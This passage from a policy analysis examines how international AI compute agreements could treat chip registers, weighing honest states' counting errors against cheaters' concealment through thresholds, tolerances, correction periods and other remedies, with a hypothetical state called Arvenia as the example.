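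A series of declarations would also reveal more than a single one. Daley warns that chip inventories and related data could show how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Analysts could combine this data with satellite images and information on hiring and power use, or store it until better AI systems could extract more from it. If Arvenia updated its register every 90 days, for example, rivals would see where it was expanding and how fast. Arvenia might then report less, which would make its rivals more suspicious and lead them to ask for more information. Daley therefore expects that better monitoring technology could sometimes make agreement harder.

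### When an honest state miscounts

Suppose an honest state's register covers 1 million chips, each equivalent to an H100, in 2,000 clusters. If the total is wrong by 0.5 percent, the error is 5,000 chips, more than 300 times a reporting threshold of 16 chips. This could be an honest mistake, for example if a ministry thought the rules excluded chips in storage or a company forgot a building it had just bought.

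This comparison overstates the problem if the missing chips are scattered in ones and twos, because the threshold applies to clusters. But the state must also describe each cluster correctly. If each of the 2,000 entries independently has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a mistake, the register will contain ten mistakes on average. The chance of no mistakes is 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A state with 200 clusters and the same error rate would have a 37 percent chance of filing a register with no mistakes. If every mistake or omission counted as a breach, as it does on the broadest reading of Resolution 1441, the larger state would almost certainly be in breach on the day it filed.

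Openness would then put the honest state at a disadvantage. If journalists, employees and analysts have a 10 percent chance of noticing each of its ten mistakes in a given year, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A closed state that had hidden a large cluster might face a 5 percent chance of exposure that year. The honest state would be 13 times as likely as the cheat to face a proven accusation.

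A rule this strict could also weaken the reaction to serious violations. Governments that had seen dozens of trivial breaches would have less reason to take the next one seriously, and a state that was cheating could point to its accusers' own errors.

### Protecting honest states, and what it gives up

Negotiators could make a declaration safer for honest states in at least five ways, but each would also make the declaration harder to prove false.

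| Remedy | How it protects honest states | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reporting threshold | Universities and small companies need not report | A cheat can keep clusters just below the threshold |
| Confidential filing | Competitors and the public do not see the list | Fewer people can compare the list with what they know |
| Stated tolerance | A small miscount is not a breach | A cheat can hide chips up to the tolerance |
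| Correction period | States can fix mistakes without a penalty | A cheat can use hidden chips first and declare them later |
| Penalties only for knowing falsehood | Carelessness does not lead to sanctions | Accusers must show what officials knew |

Raising the threshold from 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents would spare many small owners. But by Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster just below 1,000 could reach their proposed limit on training in about 12 days. The higher threshold would weaken detection less than this suggests, because satellites are unlikely to find such a cluster anyway, though an employee or an invoice might reveal it. Baker and colleagues also warn that several small violations can add up to a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting each threshold at half the size that the parties ultimately want to catch, but this would again cover some of the small owners.

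Confidential filing would protect companies from competitors but would not protect a state from its main rival, which would receive the declaration. Sealing the declaration with a hash would hide its contents from the rival too, at least until the state opened it. In 2025, governments restricted 65 percent of the biological reports to treaty members. Several experts who spoke to Shearer and colleagues doubted that this secrecy was necessary, since the same governments routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information elsewhere. Some delegations suggested restricting only the sensitive parts and publishing the rest, which would also work for a list of data centers.

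A tolerance of 1 percent would excuse the honest state's error of 5,000 chips. It would also let a cheating state with a million chips hide 10,000, enough to reach the training limit in about 28 hours. Negotiators could set a tighter tolerance for the national total than for individual sites, because random errors partly cancel out. If the counts at 2,000 clusters are typically off by five chips each, some too high and some too low, the total will typically be off by 5 × √2,000, or about 224. A shortfall of 5,000 would suggest either a lie or a shared cause, such as a misread definition. Negotiators could also apply the tolerance only to counts at listed sites, so that it never excused the omission of a whole building.

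A correction period has to be long enough for a company to trace a lost shipment, perhaps 60 days. That is also long enough for a cheat to train a model on a hidden cluster and then declare the chips as a late entry. The safeguard against Assad's tactic in Syria, which is to excuse only corrections that a state makes before anyone confronts it, would not prevent this. The agreement could require the state to explain how the chips had been used, but other governments might not be able to check the explanation.

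Penalizing only knowing falsehoods would best protect honest governments, but it would also make it easiest for dishonest ones to escape penalties by blaming a company or a junior official. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial answer. A government with suitable reporting channels can reasonably be expected to notice violations on its own territory before foreigners do, so its failure to report one may indicate complicity. This inference is much stronger for 50,000 chips than for 50. Accusers could also point to signs of concealment, such as false names on invoices.

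Other governments would have options between declaring a breach and doing nothing. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of compute clusters, and partial penalties. An honest state could often settle the matter at the clarification stage by producing its purchase records. Investigations and intrusive checks would need its consent, unless the agreement already provided for them.

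The remedies weaken a declaration most when negotiators adopt all of them. Suppose Arvenia declares 400,000 H100-equivalents and a defector then reveals four unlisted clusters of 900 each. With a reporting threshold of 16 and no tolerance for error, each cluster would show that the declaration was incomplete. With a threshold of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1 percent, none would be large enough to report, and their total of 3,600 would be within the permitted error of 4,000. Even if the clusters were larger, Arvenia might still have time to correct the register, or could claim that it did not know about them.

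Negotiators could limit this loss by being lenient about common mistakes and strict about unlikely ones. A count 2 percent too low at a listed site is probably a clerical error, but an unlisted building with 20,000 H100s probably isn't, because somebody paid roughly $600 million for the chips. An agreement could let states freely correct counts at listed sites, but presume that a government knew about any unlisted site above 10,000 H100-equivalents unless it could show otherwise. That rule would seldom penalize honest states. But they would still have to reveal their largest sites to rivals who could not tell whether the list was complete, and a cheat could still hide a cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents.
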